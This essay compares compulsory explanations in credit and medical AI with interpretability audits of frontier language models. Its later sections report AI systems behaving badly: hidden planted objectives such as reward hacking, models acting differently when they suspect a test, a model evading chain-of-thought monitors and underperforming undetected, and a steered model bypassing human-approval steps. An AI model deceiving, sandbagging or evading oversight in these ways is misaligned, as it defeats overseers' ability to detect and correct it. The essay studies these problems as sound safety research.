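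The change also gives researchers a chance to see what compulsion added. Orrick reports that the old guidance led banks to invest heavily in regular validation and documentation, and that some critics thought examiners and banks applied it more rigidly than its writers intended. If banks now drop the annual paperwork but keep checking whether a model's design makes sense, that would suggest they find those checks useful. But a bank might also drop a useful check to save money, or keep a useless one in case the rules change back.

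### Medical devices

American medicine has no equivalent of the refusal letter. Most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The evidence is mainly its accuracy on test cases. A manufacturer may include a heat map, but the FDA doesn't generally require an explanation of each output.

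An explanation can also help exempt software from regulation as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt if, among other conditions, the clinician can review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the heat maps in the chest X-ray and mammogram studies would not have exempted a product from FDA review.

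Medicine is a useful comparison for credit. Researchers have tested radiology's mostly voluntary explanations in randomised trials, but hardly anyone has tested the compulsory explanations in credit. This is surely partly because medicine has a strong tradition of trials. It may also be because lenders have to send explanation letters whatever a trial finds, so they gain little by paying for one.

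### Does any frontier rule require a look inside?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to explain frontier models. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025. The evaluations suggested in its safety chapter include question sets, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A developer can do all of these without examining the model's activations.

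The duty could expand over time because it refers to the "state of the art". If most leading developers used probes for deception before every release, a regulator could reasonably ask why one of them hadn't. Each developer's duty would then depend on what its competitors do, which gives developers a slight reason not to make an expensive method look standard.

California's frontier law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before release, and report serious incidents. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. Interpretability would be most useful for this risk, but the law lets the developer choose the method. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. The White House accord of September 2026 is an agreement, not a statute, so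 a developer wouldn't break the law just by skipping an inspection.

California's law can indirectly compel a developer to examine a model's internals. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it promises in that framework to examine a model's internals before every release, it has to do so or publish a revised framework with a justification. But it can avoid the risk by writing that it "may" use such methods. The penalty therefore makes a firm promise more believable but also gives developers a reason not to make one.

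Amodei argued in 2025 that a requirement to inspect model internals would be premature, because it wasn't clear what a law should tell companies to do. Later events partly support him. If lawmakers had required an SAE review of every frontier model in 2024, developers would have had to continue those reviews after Google DeepMind cut back its own SAE research in 2025, and their researchers would have spent time on a method that simpler ones had often matched.

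He proposed that governments instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. This would not require them to use any particular method. The disclosures would be useful for a forecast only if they had to include inspections that found nothing and models released without inspection, because companies could otherwise describe only their most successful uses of interpretability.

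### What compulsion does to the observed rate

The lender in the previous section sent 80,000 refusal letters and corrected 40 decisions as a result, or one in 2,000. Suppose it had explained only the 4,000 refusals that its staff doubted, and that these included 36 of the 40 mistakes. The rate would rise to about one in 111, with the same explanations and staff. Explanations would seem 18 times as useful judging by the rate alone, although four people would have lost their corrections.

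Frontier interpretability resembles the second lender. Nobody has to run a sparse autoencoder over every model, so researchers look where they suspect something or have a tool that suits the question. This is a sensible use of scarce time, and it raises the share of inspections that produce useful findings. A legal duty would add inspections, but these would probably find less on average, because staff would already have done the most promising ones.

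Reporting distorts the rate further. Let q be the true share of inspections that change a decision, a the chance that the developer publishes one that did, and b the chance that it publishes one that didn't. A reader of the published record sees

observed rate = qa / [qa + (1 − q)b]

Suppose 5 percent of inspections change a decision. If developers publish half of those and a tenth of the rest, the rate among published inspections is 0.025 / 0.120, or about 21 percent, which is about four times the true rate.

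Selective publication can also understate how often inspections change something. A developer might publish a paper on how its model does arithmetic and keep quiet about a finding that made it retrain a model. If it publishes half of the inspections that changed nothing and a tenth of those that changed something, a true rate of five percent appears as about one percent. Researchers don't know these publication rates for any developer. Overstatement seems more likely for methods that a company wants to promote, and understatement for findings that reveal a weakness in a product. Most published cases are probably success stories.

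Inspections that never happen are a separate problem, because even an honest published record wouldn't show them. Amodei worries that AI is advancing faster than interpretability, and each release raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If a study needs three weeks and the launch is in one, a developer under no legal duty can skip the study and leave no record of the decision. A lender is legally required to send a letter explaining a credit denial, even when it is busy.

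A deadline also changes the explanations people produce. Regulation B gives lenders 30 days, and a large lender can only meet that limit by computing its reasons automatically. The resulting explanations are short, standard and easy to produce. A legal duty to inspect frontier models before release would probably have a similar effect, with developers running probes prepared in advance and doing fewer open-ended investigations, such as the one in which DeepMind's researchers noticed that question marks had spoiled their data.

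A partial duty to explain may be worse than no duty or a universal one. An American Banker article on Anthropic's research into how Claude reasons warns that if better tools let banks inspect how a model reached an answer, regulators and auditors may eventually ask whether they did. A cautious lawyer might then prefer that the bank not buy the tool. A duty that applies to everyone would remove this incentive not to look, while liability only for those who looked would strengthen it.

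A forecaster shouldn't directly compare how often compulsory explanations changed decisions with how often explanations did so in published interpretability research. The credit record understates how useful an explanation would be to someone who suspects a fault, and the published frontier record probably overstates how useful a typical inspection is. A fairer measure would be the share of faults in each setting that explanations helped to correct, but nobody has those figures for either.

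### Banks that look inside language models

Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays writing in a personal capacity, combined the two practices in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025). They applied interpretability methods to financial tasks, partly to meet regulators' expectations. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan had already studied how attention works in GPT-2 Small, a very small language model, when it is prompted to spot possible violations of fair lending law, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2024), though Tatsat and Shater believed their own work was the first of its kind in finance.

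In one of the 2025 experiments, on biased lending, Tatsat and Shater looked for SAE components that responded strongly to invented sentences about gender, marital status or ethnicity. They then measured the share of active components in a new text that were related to bias, and flagged the text if that share passed a threshold. A note that called a single mother with irregular income high-risk scored 0.405. A note that blamed a refusal on high default rates among female entrepreneurs scored 0.364. Two notes mentioning only ordinary financial factors scored 0.283 and 0.250.

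The published table has five sentences, and the flagged ones state the prejudice openly, so a compliance officer could have found them by reading. Some of the components have labels that refer to discussion of bias rather than bias itself, so they might also flag an applicant's complaint that another lender had refused her because she was a woman. The harder case for a bank is a refusal that gives a neutral reason, such as occupation, because the text contains nothing to flag.

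The steering result looks better. A small Google model, Gemma 2B, sorted financial statements into five classes from very negative to very positive. Strengthening a component linked to credit risk raised the number of very positive statements it classified correctly from 654 to 953, and accuracy improved in the other classes too. But the steered model was compared only with the unsteered one. Since prompting beat SAE steering in AxBench, a better prompt might have done as well.

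Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a later paper with the same main title, turned to AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as placing a trade or sending an instruction to a client. Their monitor reads the model's activations just before each step. It averages them over the last 32 tokens, passes them through existing SAEs at several layers, and feeds the resulting components z to two probes. One estimates whether the step requires a tool, such as a lookup or a calculation:

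p = σ(w·z + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The other probe classifies the next action as low, medium or high risk. The researchers trained both probes on recorded agent tasks and applied the method to two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B.

This monitor has almost the same form as a credit scorecard. Suppose it has learned a weight of 1.2 for a component labelled "account or transaction", a weight of 2.0 for one labelled "outbound communication", and a constant of −3. If the first component has a strength of 1.0 at some step and the second has a strength of 1.5, the total is 1.2 + 3.0 − 3 = 1.2, which gives a probability of about 0.77. An auditor can see that outbound communication contributed most, just as a credit applicant can see that she lost the most points for her occupation.

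If the bank lets the monitor block an action, those reasons accurately explain the block, but not why the agent tried to take the action. To find which components affect the probe's answer, Tatsat and Shater set some to zero and check whether the answer changes. They acknowledge that this test gives evidence about the monitor, and that to learn what causes the agent's choices, they would have to change its activations while it runs.

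They also acknowledge that a probe on the raw activations predicts better. They kept the SAE because a high-stakes financial business needs evidence for audits and for tracing the causes of failures, and a raw probe gives only an unexplained score. Google DeepMind's team, which faced no such demand, saw a similar loss of accuracy as a reason to do less work on SAEs. People in regulated industries may therefore keep using methods that frontier developers have good reason to drop, and this continued use would be weak evidence of how well the methods catch faults.

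For risky actions, a simpler safeguard would often be enough. Software can check a proposed payment against a list of permitted actions before carrying it out, without reading any activations. The monitor has a clearer advantage when the agent fails to take a required action. If an agent skips a compliance check, the software has no proposed action to block, but a high score on the first probe could send the step to a person.

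Banks are poorly placed to use such a monitor on the models they mostly rely on. Tatsat and Shater wrote in 2025 that financial firms had not yet widely adopted these methods. A Hacker News user called ashater, who appears to be Shater, said the industry mostly used closed models from outside vendors, which are very hard to validate or interpret. He wanted banks to move to open-weight models, because a bank can't read activations that a vendor doesn't share. For now, the legal duty to explain falls on institutions that mostly lack access to the models' internals, and not on the developers who have it.

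## What kind of fault is being sought, and does anything hide it?

A bank that could read every activation in its vendor's language model would still need to know what to look for. People who check credit scorecards work from a familiar list of mistakes. Auditors of frontier models look for faults such as hidden goals, and nobody can yet say with confidence what a hidden goal would look like inside a network.

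An explanation is most useful when an expert would recognise the fault and outcomes alone would not expose it. If loan losses would reveal a fault within a month, the lender can watch its losses instead. Showing an expert a fault she would not recognise achieves nothing. The table gives rough answers for seven faults.

| Fault | Would an expert recognise it on sight? | Would outcome data expose it? |
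|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | Usually, from the variable's name | Yes, once the lender uses the model |
| A proxy for race | Sometimes | Repayment data wouldn't; a comparison of groups might |
| A wrong-signed variable | Yes, in a readable model | Usually, unless past decisions created the pattern |
| A scanner mark read as disease | Yes, if the mark is visible | Usually, at a new hospital |
| A hidden objective | No | Only if the model acts on it where someone is checking |
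| Knowing deception | Not from the words alone | It shows that a statement was false, but not why |
| Unstated evaluation awareness | No | Only if someone compares tests with real use |

Leaked data are facts in the training set that nobody would have at the time of the decision. Suppose a lender trains a model on old loans and includes the number of calls each borrower got from the collections department. The model predicts past defaults very well, because the department mostly calls people who have stopped paying. A validator who saw "collection calls" at the top of the model's list of factors would spot the mistake at once. Live results would also expose it, since new applicants have had no calls, but the lender might make a year of bad loans first.

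A proxy for race is harder to find. Compliance officers know that a postcode can stand in for race, but three harmless-looking variables can do the same together, and Shapley values would split their joint effect into three unremarkable shares. Repayment data won't help if the proxy predicts repayment well. Comparing approval rates between racial groups would help more, but American lenders generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages, so for other loans they have to estimate it.

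A variable with the wrong sign moves the score in the wrong direction, as when a scorecard adds points for late payments. Anyone who reads the scorecard can see the mistake, and repayment data usually contradict it. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model was an exception, since it fit the data because hospitals had given patients with asthma good care.

Faults in frontier models are harder to see. Suppose a model gives sound financial advice but leans slightly towards its developer's products. An expert who read one answer would find it reasonable. Someone who compared a thousand answers might notice the lean, but only if she thought to sort them by product.

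Knowing deception can be hard to tell apart from a mistake. If a coding agent reports that its tests passed when they failed, the log exposes the false report but doesn't show whether the agent misread the result or had represented the failure correctly and reported success anyway. A developer needs to know which happened, because it would address a misreading with better tools and a deception with different training. The activations might contain the answer. Evaluation awareness is a worse problem, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in use, which makes the outcome data themselves unreliable.

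A reliable internal method would be more useful for finding these three faults than for finding most faults in a scorecard, because easier checks exist for those. It would also be harder to build, because researchers have few confirmed natural examples to test it on.

### What a second hospital reveals

In medicine, the easy way to check a model is to test it on patients from somewhere new. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images. The network reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, where guessing would score 0.5. It reached 0.815 on images from Indiana University,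 which had supplied none of the training data.

Ranking patients only by hospital would have scored 0.861 on the combined images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so its score on the combined images depended heavily on the difference between the hospitals. A second network could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9 percent of the time. When Zech and colleagues built training sets in which one hospital had ten times the pneumonia rate of the other, scores on new images from those hospitals rose, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana. They found all this from outcome data, without needing to explain individual predictions.

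Testing a model at a second hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), the preprint of the study described earlier, reports that COVID-19 detectors lost half of their predictive performance on data from elsewhere. But networks could also recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and they could still do so at new hospitals. If men had COVID-19 more often than women at both hospitals, a detector could use sex as a clue and keep part of its accuracy at the second without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals should treat explainable AI as a prerequisite for using such models.

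Their evidence supports a narrower claim. Heat maps often highlighted the small left and right markers on the images, whose style differed between the sick and healthy datasets. The team then swapped markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. That is a strong result because they checked the heat maps by changing the image. But a heat map for a detector that relied on sex would probably highlight parts of the chest, where a radiologist expects highlights.

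*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "confounding feature" for anything a person would clearly rule out, such as a difference between X-ray machines. The definition fits pen marks beside a skin lesion, one of the examples in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), but it fits sex badly, since sex can affect a patient's real risk. An expert's ability to recognise a fault on sight depends on whether experts already agree that it is a fault.

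### Signals that nobody suspects

DeGrave's team already had reason to suspect a fault, because the detectors had failed elsewhere. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user has no such suspicion. They took X-rays of children's hands and pasted a hospital tag onto every image in the pre-puberty group, so that a model for estimating bone age could learn to use the tag. In other versions the false signal was a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

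They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to a clean image switched the prediction to the matching group more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time. This let them compare explanations of models they knew to be faulty or sound. They tested feature attribution maps, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

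The maps marked the tag when the image contained it. On the bone-age task, the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But an engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it, and the maps for those images can't reveal it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

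For three of the four methods, the fault did change the maps of clean images, which only weakly resembled the sound model's (scores of 0.35 to 0.39). But the engineer normally has no sound model to compare against, and she still couldn't tell from a changed map of a clean hand X-ray that hospital tags are the problem.

The attribution methods also raised false alarms. They tended to highlight a tag in an image even when the model ignored it. An engineer who relies on such a map can therefore end up trying to fix a model that was working properly.

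Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked them to rate on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some were warned that the model might rely on false signals. Without the warning, the median rating for the faulty models was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who saw any kind of explanation. A 3 is neutral, and they conclude that no type of explanation led these participants to conclusively reject the faulty models. With the warning, only users of the concept method rejected them, with a median rating of 2. People who had the warning but no explanation still gave the faulty models a median rating of 4.

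The concept method requires the user to name a concept before testing for it, so a developer who wants to know whether a model has a concealed goal would have to guess the goal first. Probes have the same limitation.

The study covers image classifiers and three families of methods, and it may understate what other methods can do. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to it, proposes a different way of scoring explanations and argues that some explanations may detect unsuspected signals. In a small example from language models, Google DeepMind's researchers noticed the question marks in their harmful-intent data without being told to look for them. Sparse autoencoders have an advantage over heat maps here because their labels can suggest a hypothesis, though that leaves open how often the hypothesis is right.

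### Searching for a planted fault

Researchers measure how well hidden faults can be found by running auditing games on models with planted faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams detected a hidden reward-hacking objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the search to an AI agent and ran it thousands of times.

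The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours. Some were serious, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others were whimsical, such as growing defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which produced 56 models.

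The searching agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each trial it could chat with the target and had at most one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses. A judge model counted the search as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard because the other nine could be wrong.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts and collect the target's responses, without looking inside the target, and raised success to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. Tools that read or changed activations helped with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the milder method against confession. Average success on these rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. The same tools made little difference with models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the same milder training.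 With models given the stricter training, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

An SAE did help in some searches. One model criticised proposed AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose components pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. Other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 runs. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE surfaced components about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The data scientists who saw a jump at age 38 similarly had the evidence on the screen but didn't work out what it meant.

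Steering the target towards honesty reduced success the most, to 22.3 percent. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

A planted fault can be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, readable part of the network, whereas a fault that emerges over months of ordinary training may spread more widely. The searcher also knows that there is a fault to find. Both differences make the test too easy. But the researchers also trained their models not to confess, and a natural fault might not be concealed in this way, so the test could also be too hard. Models trained on conversations seem closer to the natural case than models trained on documents about themselves, and the internal tools gave almost no help with the conversation-trained models.

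The agent was also weak at searching by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may get more from the same tools. But tools can look better when people try them after learning the answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which a single team searched ten models for deliberate underperformance, warns that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that people would have succeeded without the answers.

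### How often an alarm is right

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often a tool would accuse a sound model. A developer needs that figure too. Suppose a test catches 75 percent of faulty models and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound ones. Both numbers are invented, and they are probably flattering. If p is the share of models that have the fault, s the share of faults the test catches and f the rate of false alarms, then

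share of alarms that are right = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

Suppose an auditor checks 400 models with a test that flags 75 percent of faulty models and 5 percent of sound ones. If one model in four is faulty, the test flags 75 of the 100 faulty models and 15 of the 300 sound ones, so 83 percent of the flagged models are faulty. If only one in a hundred is faulty, the same test flags three of the four faulty models and about 20 of the 396 sound ones, so only 13 percent of the flagged models are faulty.

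An alarm that is right 13 percent of the time is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of a fault thirteenfold. That is easily enough to justify another week of testing, but hardly enough to justify cancelling a release. A second test with the same error rates would raise the figure to about 69 percent if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. Two probes trained on the same examples would not meet that condition, and two AI auditors built on the same model might not either.

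When a fault is rare, a clean result gives the auditor less reassurance than she might hope, because the model was very probably sound before she tested it. If 1 model in 100 has the fault, a clean result lowers the chance that this one does to about 1 in 377.

Validators can learn roughly how common a fault is, because banks use many models and later see who repaid. Frontier developers can't learn this from experience. A company that releases six models a year, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hidden objective, would wait about 17 years, on average, for the first case. It has to estimate that chance by argument, and people who disagree about how common hidden objectives are will interpret the same alarm very differently.

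Rarity isn't a problem for every fault. Evaluation awareness seems to be common in recent models, so an alarm for it will usually be right. It is harder to find out how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, and a yes-or-no alarm can't measure that.

The arithmetic also applies within a single model. If an agent examines 2,000 sound components and wrongly flags 5 percent of them, it produces 100 suspicious findings about a model with no faults. An auditor who writes up the most striking of the 100 can make a convincing case against any model. Deciding beforehand which components would count as evidence reduces this risk, but it also makes the auditor less likely to notice anything unexpected.

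### Who gains if the fault stays hidden

The faults discussed so far have only been hard to see. In some cases someone or something also obstructs the search, and in credit that is usually a person with a motive.

A lender gains from an explanation that makes its model look fair, and so does a vendor that wants a bank's validator to approve its scoring system. Either can choose the most flattering of several defensible explanations without inventing anything, as Ulrike von Luxburg argued of lenders. *Explainer Divergence Scores* cites research that questions whether explanation methods hold up when someone is trying to mislead them. The usual protection is a reader who doesn't depend on the seller, such as an examiner with the legal power to demand the model itself and run a different tool on it. Lenders and vendors also risk losing licences, contracts and their reputations.

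An applicant has the opposite interest. She wants the model's reasons to be accurate because she intends to act on them. If her letter lists high card balances as a reason, she can pay off debt, which makes her a better risk, or rearrange her accounts so that the balances look lower on the day the lender checks. In the second case, telling her the true reason has made the model less accurate. The lender will eventually see this in its repayment data and can adjust the scorecard. There is little published evidence on how often lenders or applicants do any of this, so experience with credit models gives a forecaster little idea of how well explanations hold up under deliberate manipulation.

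A frontier model's own behaviour can hide a fault, because it can depend on cues that the model is being tested. Training may cause this unintentionally, since rewarding good conduct in settings that look like tests may teach a model to recognise those settings as well as to behave. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic reported that its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that this makes their conduct in real use harder to predict.

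Fines and lost licences restrain lenders but don't deter a model. Internal evidence might help, because an auditor can look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, even when its words show none. But if a developer keeps adjusting a model until an internal monitor stops raising alarms, the developer can't tell whether the fault is gone or the monitor no longer detects it. A bank that tunes a scorecard until its fairness report looks clean has the same problem, although it can still compare approval rates afterwards.

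### When written reasoning becomes weaker evidence

Developers have relied heavily on the chain of thought, which older models didn't offer and which a person or another model can read for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their design choices would affect it. The chain of thought is text that the model produces, so reading it is not interpretability in the sense used here. If it stays reliable, the case for studying activations is weaker.

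In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models were poor at controlling their written reasoning, which made it harder for them to leave out incriminating information. Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the model's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

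OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor. That is encouraging, but if the system that raised the flags relied partly on written reasoning, the drop could mean that misconduct became either rarer or harder to see. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

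OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examined what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Base models that predict text better, and some changes in architecture, let a model solve harder problems without writing down its steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI acknowledges that these abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they suggest that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Competition may also make monitoring harder. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra, mainly because other developers might copy and extend the technique until no human could follow a model's reasoning.

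The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, has found the same trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that several of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this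 up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

A model's written reasoning can mislead even when nobody has tried to suppress it. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, described in the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 percent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since objected that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. As in the dispute over heat maps, the verdict depends on how researchers score faithfulness.

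Exame also reports an AISI simulation in which a reviewer did worse when it had more explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not published the number of records or an explanation for the difference, and other experiments have found cases where reading the reasoning helped. The reviewer may have accepted plausible justifications for actions it would otherwise have questioned, which is the danger that critics of XAI see in giving clinicians persuasive explanations.

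If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, internal evidence becomes more useful even if it doesn't improve. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought catches 80 of every 100 violations, and a probe on the activations catches 30 percent of violations, whether or not the monitor catches them. The probe then adds 6 violations to the monitor's 80, because it catches 30 percent of the 20 that the monitor missed. If the monitor catches only 40, the same probe adds 18. The probe's contribution triples, but the two together catch 58 violations instead of 86.

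OpenAI already uses internal evidence in this way. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, activation probes form the first layer of the company's expanded monitoring, before other models review the reasoning and tool use. Basu and colleagues proposed the same modest role for probes in medical triage, where a score would send a doubtful case for closer review. Monitoring actions will probably take over some of the work, since OpenAI names actions alongside activations as evidence that doesn't depend on the written reasoning, and a monitor can check a tool call without knowing why the model made it.

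The argument depends on probes continuing to work as written reasoning declines, which may prove false. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything down must do more of the computation in its activations, so there is more there for a probe to read. But a probe trained on an older model's activations has to be retrained for a new model, and its training examples may not cover what the new model does without writing it down. A developer can check by staging known violations in each new model and counting how many the retrained probe catches. This test would share a weakness with the planted behaviours in *AuditBench*, because the developer can only stage faults it has already imagined.

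## What has looking inside frontier models changed so far?

OpenAI uses activation probes to help pick out which of its agents' actions need a closer look, a small decision made constantly. Less has been documented about the role of interpretability in larger decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic has published the most about these, in the system cards for its Claude models. The cards from 2025 and 2026 show its researchers using evidence from inside the models to test, train and describe them. No clear case has emerged in which such evidence stopped or delayed a release.

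### Testing a model that suspects a test

The best-known success concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Nanda recounts that the model at first showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had become much better than earlier models at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again. Nanda stresses that the method was crude. It needed only one pair of prompts and used nothing from the years of work towards a near-complete understanding of networks.

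Nanda works for a competitor and has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, though he does have an interest in showing that interpretability is useful. Under the counterfactual test, his example counts as a change in how Anthropic tests models. Without the subtraction, Anthropic would have had a near-perfect score that it had reason to distrust, and it would probably have released Sonnet 4.5 anyway. But it has since measured or suppressed test recognition in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which it could not have done in this way without access to activations.

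For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and then repeated its automated audits, its tests of deception and flattery, and a set of biology questions. Anthropic later described a modest rise in several kinds of misaligned behaviour as typical of its earlier models. It wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that misaligned behaviour had increased in some areas, such as the ability to conceal sabotage, but that none of the increases was large enough to affect its deployment assessment. Anthropic then released Opus 4.6 and later Opus 4.7, which it had studied with the same internal measures it went on to use for Mythos 5.

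The card for Mythos 5 gives the fullest account of the method. (Anthropic released this model in June 2026 in two forms. The general public gets Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners gets Mythos 5, without some of them.) The researchers computed three directions, each the difference between a model's activations on prompts that contain an idea and on matching prompts that don't. One direction contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation. Another contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the last contrasted an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching with one that doesn't. They then inhibited each direction in turn at every layer:

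h′ = h − 0.01 · c · v

h is the model's activation, v is the direction, and c is a scaling factor that makes a strength of 1 equal to the average size of an activation in the middle layer. The change is therefore roughly 1 percent of a typical activation, which leaves the quality of the model's writing nearly intact. For comparison, the researchers made the same change with five meaningless directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

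Inhibiting the direction for behaving differently under observation had the clearest effect. In 200 audit scenarios, chosen because they often aroused suspicion, the model mentioned the possibility of a test significantly less often and misbehaved significantly more. It more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, and it bypassed steps that required a person's approval. The other two directions had smaller and less consistent effects. Inhibiting the meaningless directions also affected misbehaviour, by a similar or smaller amount, so some of the rise may come from disturbing the model at all. Even so, its willingness to help with weapons stayed close to zero.

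In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noted a problem while reasoning and then went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that recognising that it is being tested may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one. That would be useful to know about a model that will work unobserved.

The company cites the limited size of these changes as one of four reasons it is confident it can test Mythos 5 for major problems. The experiment was worth running even though the release went ahead, because a much larger rise might have led to a different decision. Outsiders can't tell how large the rise would have had to be.

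### How far could hidden suspicion distort the results?

Anthropic used internal evidence to estimate that Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general sale, privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic judged this rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

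A simple calculation shows when that judgement would be right. Suppose that a model misbehaves at some rate r when it doesn't suspect a test, and never misbehaves when it does. If a is the share of transcripts in which it suspects one, then

observed rate = (1 − a) × r

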